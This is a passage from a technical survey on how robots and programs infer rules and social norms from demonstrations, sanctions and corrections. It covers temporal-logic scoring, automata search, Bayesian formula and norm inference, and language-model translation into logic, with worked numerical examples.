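Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, repeats the example but describes 0.69 as the chance that the episode ends at each step. That would mean a discount factor of 0.31, so one of the two descriptions is presumably a slip. The thesis also states the general argument more carefully. A reward ranks paths, and the ranking can change with details of the world, such as how time is divided into steps. A specification sorts paths into good and bad regardless of those details, provided everyone uses the same vocabulary. Vazquez-Chanlatte concedes that specifications are "by no means a panacea", since people can still specify the wrong behaviour.

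### Scoring a rule from two numbers

The 2018 program needs only two numbers for each candidate rule to choose between them: p, the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and q, the chance that a robot acting at random in the same grid would satisfy it.

The score comes from a simple model of the demonstrator, who behaves like a random robot except for satisfying the rule with probability p instead of q. Among the paths that satisfy the rule, the model has no favourites beyond those that chance would produce, and the same goes for the paths that break it. A path that satisfies the rule is therefore p/q times as likely as it would be under random actions, and a path that breaks it is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. Multiplying these ratios over n demonstrations and taking the logarithm gives

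score = n [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

where a term with p = 0 or 1 − p = 0 counts as zero. The program also gives a score of zero to any rule that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance. Without that condition, a rule and its exact opposite would always tie.

Suppose that all five demonstrations satisfy a rule that random actions would satisfy 20% of the time. Its score is 5 ln(1/0.2) = 5 ln 5, or about 8.05. A stricter rule fits only four of the five, but random actions would satisfy it just 5% of the time. Its score is

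5 [0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.95)] ≈ 9.53.

Under the model, the stricter rule is about 4.4 times as probable, so the program chooses it and treats the fifth path as a failed attempt. This tolerance has a limit, since the program would reject the stricter rule if that rule's random chance were above about 7%. Tolerating failed attempts is useful because people make mistakes, but it also means that the program can mistake a legitimate exception to a norm for an error.

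The score does not penalise complicated rules. The rule "follow one of these five paths exactly" fits every demonstration, and random behaviour would almost never satisfy it, so it would score higher than any sensible alternative. The program avoids this only because its list of candidates does not include such a rule.

### Searching 930 candidates

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues generated the list from a small grammar that combines the four tile colours with "not", "and", "if … then" and operators for "always so far", "at some time so far" and "since". After they removed rules that no path could satisfy, 930 candidates remained, including odd ones such as "the robot must be wet before it enters lava". Every candidate also included the known task.

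Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a rule is quick, but computing q means counting over all possible paths, which took 0.4 seconds per rule on average. The program avoids most of this work by using implication. For example, "never touch water" implies "never recharge while wet", because every path that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The stricter rule therefore cannot have a higher q. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, p is equal too, and the stricter rule scores at least as well, because the score falls as random chance rises. (The paper's Lemma 2 prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.)

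If the robot stayed out of the water on all five paths, the program would rank "never touch water" above the intended rule. The operator therefore has to demonstrate the robot getting wet, drying off and then recharging.

The search starts from "false", which no path satisfies, and works towards weaker rules. It computes q only when a rule fits more demonstrations than each of the stricter rules directly before it. In the experiment, it computed q for 172 rules, about 18% of the list, and recovered exactly the intended rule in roughly 95 seconds. The diagram of which rules imply which can be reused in any grid with the same propositions, but q must be recomputed because it depends on the layout.

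NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, published its reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer objected that the draft reported no results for an agent that followed the learned specifications. Another pointed out that the method can only score candidates it is given, and that the only test was a toy problem. The draft used two lists of 127 candidate rules, and the published version uses a much longer list. However, the published version still reports no run on the grid without the charger, and instead argues from logic that the robot would behave correctly there.

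### What joining two rules guarantees

The argument for logic is that two rules can be combined by conjunction, without the weight that someone must choose when adding rewards. A path scores 1 if it satisfies both rules and 0 otherwise.

A wet robot with a low battery can drive straight to a charger and recharge wet, or it can first try to reach a drying tile, which works 45% of the time and otherwise leaves it with a dead battery. If recharging is worth w and obeying the rule against recharging while wet is worth 1, the direct route is worth w. The detour is worth 0.45w + 1, because the robot obeys the rule even if its battery dies. If w is above about 1.8, the robot breaks the rule every time. Under the conjunction, which requires the robot to both recharge and obey the rule, the direct route scores 0 and the detour scores 0.45, so the robot takes the detour.

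That may not be what the operator wants if a dead battery is worse than recharging while wet. Conjunction works best for rules that should never be broken. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that a more principled way of combining rewards, based on approximately optimal policies, only limits how far the robot falls short on each reward, so the robot could still enter the lava.

Conjoining the rules also does not guarantee that both can be met. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues state that suitable paths exist in their grid, but each new grid needs its own check.

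Yes-or-no goals leave out matters of degree, such as "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that such a goal can often be replaced by a yes-or-no one, such as "win the race", if each step carries some risk of losing. With a 1% risk per step, a runner who needs 10 steps wins about 90% of the time and one who needs 20 steps about 82%, so the best plan is to hurry. But this is the same arithmetic as a discount factor of 0.99, except that the value now depends on the environment and not on the designer. Where delay carries no risk, the specification does not favor a quick route over a slow one.

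### Robots that slip

The 2018 model works properly only if actions have predictable effects or the demonstrator never reacts to events. In a slippery grid, the model treats the demonstrator as though it could foresee slips when choosing its actions. It therefore does not predict that a robot will correct its course after slipping.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replace it with a model in which each action depends only on what has happened so far. A finished path has value θ if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The program works backwards from there. Where the environment decides what happens next, it averages over the possible outcomes. Where the robot decides, it computes

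V = ln Σₐ exp(Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value after action a. The modelled robot then chooses a with probability exp(Q(a) − V), so it usually prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The program adjusts θ until this robot satisfies the rule as often as the demonstrator did.

Doing this directly means examining every possible history. With four actions and two outcomes for each, ten steps produce 8¹⁰, or about a billion, histories. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use a binary decision diagram, a compact structure that merges histories with equivalent futures and skips decisions that can't affect the result. Its size grows at most linearly with episode length. For the full lava-and-water task, the diagram had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

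They tested the model on an 8 × 8 grid where the robot slipped to the left with probability 1/32. One of the six demonstrations failed because the robot kept slipping and could not dry off within the ten-step limit. The program's input didn't indicate which one had failed. For each rule, the table gives the logarithm of how many times more likely the demonstrations are under that rule than under random actions.

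| Rule | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge and do not recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task scores 12 higher than the runner-up, which means it makes the demonstrations more than 160,000 times as likely. On its own, the rule "do not recharge while wet" explains the demonstrations worse than random actions do, presumably because a robot with no other goal would have little reason to go near a charger. Adding the rule to the known task raises the score from 4 to 27. A program may therefore be able to learn a prohibition only if it already has a description of the demonstrator's goal.

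Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also compared the two models on a single failed demonstration. The new model made the true task more than three times as likely as the alternatives. The 2018 model narrowly ranked the true task last and rated every rule below random actions. But the study scored only a few hand-picked rules and left open how to find good candidates and set their prior probabilities.

### From a list of formulas to a search over automata

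The next step was to drop the list and learn an automaton directly, since a planner needs one anyway. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) points out that this also avoids the growth in size that translating a formula into an automaton can cause. However, there are infinitely many automata, so a program can't score them all.

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) makes the search manageable by having the program invent labelled examples. In the paper's test, the robot slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a charger. Suppose the program's current guess is "recharge and avoid lava". The detour to the drying tile is surprising under this guess, because a more direct route to a charger was available. The program therefore labels the direct route as forbidden, looks for automata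 that agree with all its labels so far, and tries again. It prefers automata that make the demonstrations unsurprising, and it also prefers small ones, which adds the penalty for complexity that the 2018 score lacked.

When the program started with the task "recharge and avoid lava", it found a probable automaton from one incomplete demonstration in fewer than six rounds. This took 353 seconds, compared with 464 for a version that chose at random where to depart from the demonstration and 820 for one that tried automata in order of size. Learning the whole task from two complete demonstrations took 542 seconds.

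Both learned automata included the need to dry off, but neither matched the true task exactly. Some of the differences had no effect in that grid, so no demonstration there could have revealed them. They could still matter in other environments, as with the CleaningWorld formulas. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* gives the simpler example that a robot cannot be taught to avoid lava in a grid that has none.

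Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, searched instead for several small automata, all of which a path has to satisfy. On the same gridworld problem, this search recovered the task exactly in comparable time, whereas the single automaton had allowed a forbidden sequence of tiles. Conjunction therefore helped with learning rules as well as with combining finished ones, because a task made of separate rules is simpler to describe in parts. In another example, one automaton needed nine states to enforce two independent ordering rules that two small automata could enforce separately. *L\*LM* (2024) combined demonstrations with labelled examples and natural language, which can supply information that the grid does not.

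### New layouts, diagonal moves and a pedestrian

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) applies a faster method to the original five demonstrations. The program arranges the demonstrated sequences in a tree and merges states that appear to have similar continuations. This produces a probabilistic automaton that records which sequences are acceptable and how often the demonstrator preferred each continuation. Learning took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds in 2018.

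The automaton required the robot to recharge and to dry off after getting wet, but also to reach the charger one step after leaving the drying tile. The robot happened to do this in every demonstration that used a drying tile. The 2018 program could not have learned this rule because its grammar had no operator for "next". In a layout where the nearest charger is three steps from the drying tile, the accidental rule would forbid good behaviour. Watanabe and colleagues suggest giving more demonstrations if the coincidence was unintended.

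The result also depended on how readily the program merged states. At a more aggressive setting, the automaton lost the safety rules and required only that the robot reach a charger. Watanabe and colleagues prevent this by supplying a safety formula in advance and merging two states only if they are equivalent under that formula. They prove that the final automaton never accepts an unsafe sequence. The formula required the robot to avoid lava and, after touching water, not to recharge for ten steps unless it reached a drying tile. The designer therefore supplied most of the rule that the 2018 program had to learn.

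Unlike the 2018 study, this one ran the learned task in new settings. The planner found correct routes both in a layout where lava forced the robot to use a different charger and for a robot that could move only diagonally. These results are encouraging, but Watanabe and colleagues chose an automaton they knew was close to the true one, which an operator who doesn't know the true rule could not do.

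They also tested changing environments, which they modelled as an opponent that can make any permitted move. In a different task, an underwater robot had to find a shipwreck and catch moving fish. It succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs, with the environment's moves chosen at random. In an extended version of the charging grid, the robot also had to avoid a pedestrian.

Here the planner also used numbers to choose between acceptable plans, as one of the 2018 reviewers had suggested. One plan kept the robot's energy use to at most 12, while another allowed up to 47 but stayed closer to the behaviour that the demonstrator preferred. Both satisfied the learned task, so the numbers affected only how the robot carried it out. The drawback was that finding the available trade-offs for the charging grid took about 210 seconds of computing time. Watanabe and colleagues did not run a reward learner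 in any of these settings, so their results show that a learned rule can transfer, but not that it transfers better than a learned reward function.

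## Learning to set a table with a probability distribution over formulas

A handful of demonstrations usually fits several rules. In Watanabe and colleagues' gridworld, the robot always happened to reach a charger one step after leaving the drying tile, and the learned automaton required this. Someone who watches a host put the dishes down before the cutlery has the same problem, because the order may be a custom or an accident. A learner can avoid choosing too early by keeping both a rule that requires the order and one that doesn't, and giving each a probability.

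Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, built a learner that outputs a probability distribution over LTL formulas.

### Three kinds of clause

Every candidate formula joins clauses of three kinds with "and":

- A condition always holds: G ¬touchCentrepiece.
- An event eventually happens: dessert → F spoon.
- One event comes before another: ¬bowl U plate, which keeps the bowl off the table until the plate is there.

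Clauses of the second and third kinds can depend on a condition settled at the start, such as whether the menu includes dessert. The designer supplies the labelling function and the possible conditions and events, and the program works out which clauses belong in the formula. For a table with eight pieces and one centrepiece to avoid, there are more than 20 million possible formulas (2⁹ × 8!), even if all eight pieces have to follow a single sequence. The program therefore samples formulas instead of scoring them all.

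The prior gives the probability of each formula before any demonstration. It is a short program that generates formulas at random, including each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues wrote three versions, which differ in how they order events. The single-sequence prior shuffles all the events into one fixed order. The several-sequences prior also shuffles them, but starts a new sequence after each event with probability 0.3, and events in different sequences can happen in any order. The tree prior places events in trees, where each event must come before everything below it, and tends to produce longer chains.

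The likelihood favours restrictive formulas. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one satisfies the whole formula. Shah and colleagues treat all combinations as equally likely by chance, so each extra clause doubles the credit a formula gets from a demonstration that satisfies it. They set the penalty for violations so that one demonstration that violates the formula cancels about four that satisfy it. Their score matches that of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues if the demonstrator is nearly perfect and random behaviour satisfies each clause independently with probability 1/2.

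The coin-toss assumption makes the calculation independent of the environment, but it exaggerates the evidence for long sequences. The program counts every pair of events in a sequence as a separate clause, so a fixed order of eight events has 28 ordering clauses. One demonstration in that order multiplies the formula's credit by 2²⁸, or about 268 million, even though a random shuffle would produce the order once in 40,320 attempts.

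To estimate the final probabilities, the program starts from one formula and repeatedly proposes another. It always moves to a more probable formula, and it moves to a less probable one with a chance that depends on the ratio of the two formulas' probabilities. A formula's estimated probability is its share of the 10,000 samples.

### Plate before fork

Suppose a plate and a fork must both go on the table, and the only question is whether their order matters. The several-sequences prior assigns probability 0.3 to "no order" and 0.35 to each of the two orders. The host has no rule but happens to put the plate down first every time. The probabilities then change as follows, with one violation cancelling four good fits.

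| Demonstrations seen | Plate must come first | No order | Fork must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 1 | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | under 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | under 1% |

After three demonstrations that happen to follow the same order, the program assigns 90% probability to a rule that doesn't exist. A fourth demonstration with the fork first would lower this to 37% and raise the probability of "no order" to 63%.

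The doubling is correct for a host who chooses the order by coin toss each time, since such a host would put the plate first three times in a row only one time in eight. But a host who always starts with the plate because it is on top of the stack will do so whether or not there is a rule. The program would still count each of that host's demonstrations as support for a rule, although they provide no evidence for one.

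### Waypoints, threats and 71 dinner tables

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that had to visit marked points and avoid threats. They measured how similar a learned formula was to the true one by dividing the number of clauses the two share by the number that appear in either.

When four points had to be visited in a fixed order, the several-sequences prior eventually recovered the exact formula, but the tree prior had not done so after 30 demonstrations. When only three of five points had a fixed order, both priors ranked the true formula among their top five from 10 demonstrations onwards. A likelihood that gave every satisfied formula equal credit did worse because it favoured simple formulas that required very little. Inference took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50.

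For the real task, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a table with eight pieces while keeping their wrists away from a centrepiece. The large plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, report that with the several-sequences prior, the true formula was among the five most probable for every number of demonstrations they tried. The tree prior added ordering requirements that were not in the task. With all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon.

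Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke this accidental rule. At the intended rate, those four cancel out 16 of the 67 that followed it, leaving 51 in favour, so more demonstrations from people with the same habit would only strengthen the mistake. The mistake barely lowers the similarity score. The true formula has 12 clauses (one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order of the plates and bowl), so a formula with one false clause added still scores 12/13, or 92%. A formula can therefore reach the headline result of similarity above 90% while including a rule that nobody holds.

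Shah and colleagues say that extra ordering rules over-constrain the task but do not cause incorrect behaviour, which is true at the original table. But in a house where the forks are still in the dishwasher, a robot that had learned an unnecessary rule to place forks before spoons would not put out the spoons.

### Good and bad executions

The 2018 version learned only from good examples. The 2023 version also accepts executions labelled as bad, which count against every formula they satisfy. In the example above, a single execution that places the fork first and is labelled bad would nearly eliminate "no order".

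Shah and colleagues tested the extension on simulated air-combat exercises with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert judged whether each of 24 missions had achieved three objectives, and the program had to reproduce these judgements on missions it had not seen. They compared the program with neural networks, the best of which was a transformer. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both false alarms and missed cases. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the learners trained only on successful missions.

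| Objective | F1, formulas | F1, transformer | Failures recognised, formulas | Failures recognised, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.67 | 0.86 | 63% | 0% |
| Destroy the target | 0.71 | 0.75 | 100% | 0% |
| Lose at most 25% of aircraft | 0.88 | 0.83 | 63% | 0% |

When trained on both good and bad examples, the transformer did better than the formula learner on two of the three objectives. Without bad examples, the transformer classified every mission as a success, while the formula learner still recognised most failures. This matters for learning norms because demonstrators rarely show violations on purpose. However, there were only 24 missions, and experts had already reduced the flight data to a short list of relevant propositions.

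The learned formulas again contained accidental clauses. The formula for limiting losses also required the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters and release its weapons, because these events usually accompanied success. A mission with no losses would therefore fail the formula if it met no enemy.

### Planning with several formulas at once

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) describes four ways a robot can act on a distribution over formulas. It can satisfy only the most likely formula. It can satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities, which suits cases where each formula comes from a different expert. It can minimise regret, which means maximising the total probability of the formulas it satisfies minus that of the formulas it breaks. Or it can drop the least likely formulas, up to a chosen level of risk, and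 minimise regret over the rest.

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to "place the bowl" and 0.3 to "place the plate and then the bowl". Placing only the bowl scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on the regret measure, while placing the plate and then the bowl scores 1 because it satisfies both formulas. The robot therefore puts out the plate, even though it assigns a probability of only 0.3 to the formula that requires it.

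Shah and colleagues tried three of these options on a robot arm, leaving out the one that satisfies as many formulas as possible. They used the distribution learned from 30 table-setting demonstrations. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most likely.

| Planning rule | Formulas used | Correct robot runs, of 20 | Correct simulated runs, of 20,000 | Different orders in simulation |
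|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | 1 | 12 | 9,920 | 10,215 |
| Drop up to 30% | 3 | 20 | 19,987 | 4,882 |
| Drop up to 10% | 4 | 20 | 19,995 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 20 | 19,997 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, so the robot that relied on it failed about half the time. Using two more formulas almost eliminated the failures. But using more formulas reduces flexibility. The minimum-regret robot used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders because it also obeyed rules that were probably accidental. (The first robot's total is higher than 6,720 because it includes incorrect orders.) Planning also takes more computation, since the product model has to track the robot's progress on every formula. With 25 formulas and 256 arrangements of the table, it had 774,400 states.

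All of these runs used the table from the demonstrations, where one plan could satisfy every important formula. The distribution becomes more useful when a new setting forces a choice. Suppose the robot from the plate-and-fork example now assigns a 90% probability to the rule that the plate comes first. It receives a tray with the fork lying on the plate, and the only place it can put the fork is its final position. A robot that keeps only the most likely formula would find no acceptable plan. The minimum-regret robot would place the fork first and could report that this had only a 10% chance of being acceptable. A robot that may drop formulas with a combined probability of up to 10% would also find no acceptable plan, because it would still have to satisfy "plate first", which holds 90% of the probability.

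The robot would do better still by asking. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, had a robot look for the execution with the closest to a 50% chance of being acceptable, perform it and ask whether it was. In the bowl example, it would place the bowl alone, since that is acceptable under one formula but not the other. In simulations, this learner came closer to the true formula than one given the same total number of executions, all of them demonstrations. The learner that saw only demonstrations was about as certain, so it was often confident in a wrong formula.

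In a study with 27 people, each person gave two demonstrations and judged three of the robot's attempts. The robot then set the table correctly in three final runs for every participant, but its most probable formula matched the true one for only 16 of the 27. As in CleaningWorld, the learner could behave correctly in training without having found the right formula.

### What the templates leave out

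However much data it gets, this learner cannot learn a norm that its three kinds of clause cannot express. For example, the water rule, "after stepping in water, dry off before recharging", applies whenever the robot gets wet, but conditions in the templates are fixed at the start. If every demonstration showed a robot getting wet, drying off and recharging, the learner could infer "water, then drying tile, then charger". A dry robot in a new building would then have to step in water before it could recharge. The learner also cannot learn rules about repeated requests or deadlines unless the designer builds them into the propositions.

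The distribution does not show this, because its probabilities add up to 100% over the available formulas even if all of them are wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest adding other common patterns to the library.

Like Kasenberg and Scheutz's genetic search, *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* uses no such templates. It considers every formula up to a size limit. With a simulated teacher, the method identified all 36 target formulas from up to 5.1 million candidates. Starting from ten labelled sequences, it needed 6.2 more labels on average when it could query any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it could query only sequences that were possible in a particular environment. With that restriction, the learned formula is guaranteed to match the target only in that environment.

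### Language models as a source of rules

A person who knows the rule can also state it. Tumova and colleagues note growing interest in using language models to translate instructions into temporal logic, including work on guaranteeing that the translation is correct.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers such a guarantee. The system builds a formula one symbol at a time and asks a language model for each symbol several times. It uses each answer's share of the valid answers as a rough measure of confidence and keeps every answer whose share is above a threshold. If three quarters of the valid answers are "pick up the red box" and one quarter are "pick up the green bottle", a threshold of 0.3 leaves only the box, and the system continues. A threshold of 0.2 leaves both, so the system consults a second model and, if several options still remain, a person.

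Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold using a set of instructions with known translations. If new instructions come from the same distribution as that set, the translation is correct at least as often as the user specified. Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates as high as 99%, with a human intervention rate of 0.378%. In one comparison, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed any human help from 36.5% to 4%.

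The guarantee holds on average over instructions, so a system that is right 99% of the time could still fail on most instructions of one rare kind. It also doesn't apply to instructions unlike those in the calibration set, although Sundarsingh and colleagues report that the system still performed well when they tested it on such instructions. And it covers only the translation, so if a host says "plates first" out of habit, the system will translate the instruction accurately but produce the wrong norm.

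Models can also propose rules from demonstrations alone. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to write short Python programs that might explain what a person did. Each program takes a scene and outputs goals, their order and constraints in a small subset of LTL. A program can express "put the utensils in the pot in order of size" without naming any particular utensil, so it also applies to objects that were not in the demonstration.

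A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the program described what the person intended. For example, if a person keeps a mug upright all the way to its coaster, the planner samples other ways of moving it there. If few of them keep the mug upright, the demonstration is strong evidence for an "upright" rule. This serves the same purpose as Shah and colleagues' doubling, but it measures how rare the behaviour is instead of assuming a rate of one half. The model uses the scores to revise its programs over several rounds.

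Unlike the table-setting studies, this one tested new layouts and new objects. On 25 simulated tasks about where and in what order to move things, plans from the inferred programs succeeded in 30% of new scenes after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the planner's scores, the same model's success rates were 19% and 22%. On four long tasks for a real robot arm, the success rates with scoring were 42% after one demonstration and 57% after three, compared with 10% after three without scoring. These figures count correct plans, and the physical robot also missed or dropped some objects.

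Zandonati and colleagues use only the highest-scoring program, which they list as a limitation. In the simulated tasks, when the correct program did not rank first, it was often in the top five or ten, so planning with several programs, as Shah and colleagues did with formulas, might prevent some of the failures. Zandonati and colleagues compared their system with other uses of a vision-language model but not with a learned reward, so the results support transfer by explicit rules but do not show that rewards would do worse.

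## Inferring social rules from compliance, sanctions and corrections

People set the table to demonstrate the task to Shah and colleagues' program. A newcomer to an office or a town gets less help. People there pursue their own goals. Most of them follow norms that nobody states, some break them, and occasionally somebody objects. The newcomer has to work out which regularities are norms that bind everyone and which are only habits or personal tastes.

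### Counting what travellers avoid

Early programs for inferring norms each used one kind of evidence. Savarimuthu and colleagues looked for signs of disapproval, such as angry shouting, and searched for the acts that provoked them. This works badly where nearly everyone complies, because there is little to disapprove of. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), Oren and Meneguzzi instead inferred norms from what compliant agents avoid, using a method they first presented in 2013.

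In one example, people travel from Aberdeen to Paris under a norm against passing through London. The program recognises a traveller's goal, lists every plan that would achieve it, and compares these plans with what the traveller did. It concludes that places the traveller visited cannot be prohibited, but that places skipped on alternative routes might be. A place that every traveller visits might be obligatory. This reasoning assumes that nobody breaks a norm, so a single traveller who changes planes in London would make the program rule out the prohibition.

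To allow for violations, Oren and Meneguzzi added a version that counts the occasions that fit each candidate norm and the occasions that don't. The program accepts the norm if the ratio of the first count to the second is above a threshold. However, the ratio doesn't account for how many alternatives people had. Suppose there are ten equally good routes to Paris, only one goes through London, and no norm forbids it. About nine travellers in ten will avoid London anyway, which gives a ratio of about 9, so a program with a threshold of 5 would wrongly infer that going through London is prohibited.

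### The odds of a norm against no norm

Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, combined evidence from compliance with evidence from violations. Oren and Meneguzzi were among the authors, and the group published a full account under the same title a year later. In both papers, agents travel through a graph from a starting node to a destination, and the candidate norms come from a small part of LTL:

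- Visit node n at some point, or never visit it.
- Whenever you are at node m, go to node n next, or do not go there next.
- After visiting node m, visit node n eventually, or never visit it.

A graph with 35 nodes gives nearly 2,000 candidates. For each one, the program keeps the odds that the norm exists against the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. Every observation changes the odds by the same formula:

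new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm).

The candidate norms don't have to be mutually exclusive, which is useful because several norms can hold at once and some are indistinguishable. If every route from node a to node d goes through either b or c, then "never go from a to b" and "always go from a to c" have the same effect on anyone heading for d. If there were a third route, the two norms would have different effects.

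Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) calculate the probabilities by assuming that an agent first decides whether to respect the norm. If it does, it picks at random among the plans that comply, and otherwise it picks at random among all plans. If agents respect the norm 90% of the time and half of the available plans would break it, 95% of journeys comply, because agents who ignore the norm still comply half the time by accident. Without a norm, only 50% would. A compliant journey multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and a violation multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

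If the norm starts with a probability of 5%, its odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and they develop as follows. (The percentages treat "this norm" and "no norm" as the only possibilities.)

| Observed so far | Odds | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.053 | 5% |
| 1 compliant journey | 0.10 | 9% |
| 3 compliant journeys | 0.36 | 27% |
| 5 compliant journeys | 1.30 | 57% |
| 5 compliant journeys and 1 violation | 0.13 | 12% |

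One violation offsets the evidence from between three and four compliant journeys, but it doesn't rule out the norm. Four more compliant journeys would raise the norm's probability to 63%.

The same model avoids the mistake about London. Only one route in ten breaks the supposed norm, so 90% of journeys would comply without the norm and 99% would comply under it. Each compliant journey therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by only 1.1, while a violation multiplies them by 0.1. Nine travellers who avoid London and one who doesn't multiply the odds by 1.1⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.24, which is evidence against the prohibition.

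### What a sanction adds

The program also uses signs that somebody has punished an agent. It treats all such signs alike and doesn't know which norm a punishment was for. This is realistic, since sanctions often carry no explicit information about which rule the agent broke (*Reading the Room*, 2026).

In the experiments of Cranefield and colleagues, other agents notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice. There is also a 1% chance of punishment at any step for unrelated reasons. An action that would violate a norm is therefore punished about 98% of the time if the norm exists and 1% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing the action punished multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 98, and seeing it go unpunished multiplies them by 0.02.

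These factors combine with the evidence from the journey itself, which shifts the odds less. A punished violation multiplies the odds by 0.1 × 98 = 9.8, and an unpunished one multiplies them by about 0.002. In the example above, a punished violation after five compliant journeys would raise the probability from 57% to 93%, while an unpunished one would lower it to 0.3%.

Few real communities are so strict. If agents punished only one violation in ten, a punished violation would multiply the odds by about 1.1, which would barely change the newcomer's belief. The program receives the rates of compliance and punishment in advance, but a real newcomer would have to estimate them.

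Cranefield and colleagues compared three programs in a graph governed by seven norms. Each program inferred norms from 20 observed journeys and then followed those norms. In the table, precision is the percentage of the program's own journeys that complied with the real norms, and recall is the percentage of compliant journeys that its inferred norms allowed.

| Chance that an agent ignores the norms | Bayesian (precision, recall) | Learning from sanctions only | Plan recognition with counts |
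|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65, 96 | 45, 5 | 0, 0 |
| 30% | 67, 85 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 60% | 62, 81 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 100% | 57, 74 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The older programs failed because they inferred too many norms, which together ruled out nearly every acceptable journey. The Bayesian program did much better, but it still adopted about 18 norms when only seven were real, and at least a third of its journeys broke a real one. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the real norms came from their own program's language, so the older programs may have been unable to express them.

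The norms transfer usefully to a new member of the community, but not to a new place, because they are tied to particular nodes.

### Dropping the list of candidates

In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) removed the need to list every candidate norm. Their program generates norms from a grammar and samples them, much as Shah and colleagues' program samples formulas. The grammar describes blocks by colour and shape, so a norm can apply to blocks the observer has not seen.

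In the main test, a simulated robot cleared blocks into three zones. After putting a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could always go in zone 3. The exception is a permission, which has an effect here because it overrides an obligation. When the robot ignored the norm in at most 25% of its runs, the program gave the highest probability to the true norm or an equivalent one. Above 25%, it sometimes ranked "no norm" highest.

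Norms are "equivalent" here if they have the same effect in the task that the program observed. If the only green block to be moved is square, a norm against putting green squares in zone 1 is equivalent to one against putting any green block there. The grammar gives general terms a higher prior probability, so the program would rank the broader norm higher, but it is only a guess that this norm holds for other sets of blocks.

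### Teaching a robot about ownership

The same advantage of general terms matters for property, because no one can list every object that a robot might meet. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns rules such as

forbid trash if ownedBy any,

which means that the robot must not throw away anything that has an owner. "ownedBy" is a predicate, a relation that may or may not hold between any object and any person. The rule contains a variable where the name of an object would otherwise be. It therefore covers a mug that arrives tomorrow, provided that the robot can tell whether the mug has an owner.

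If a robot picks up a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!", it learns that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not pick the mug up, and that the first fact is the reason for the second. The robot stores these as an ownership claim, a permission for one object and a general rule.

The program can also build rules from permissions alone. When somebody forbids an action on an object, the program starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything, then adds conditions until the rule covers as few of the allowed cases as possible. If the robot may throw away an unowned block but not one of Xuan's, the condition "if ownedBy any" separates the two. When somebody allows an action that a rule forbids, the program adds an exception to the rule.

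People can also state a rule directly. The program may then narrow the rule to fit earlier permissions but never widens it, because someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "while I'm using it" but almost never means "Don't touch anybody's stuff."

The robot is often unsure who owns what. It predicts owners from an object's position and colour and from how recently each person handled it. It can also reason backwards from a prohibition, using Bayes' rule:

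P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden).

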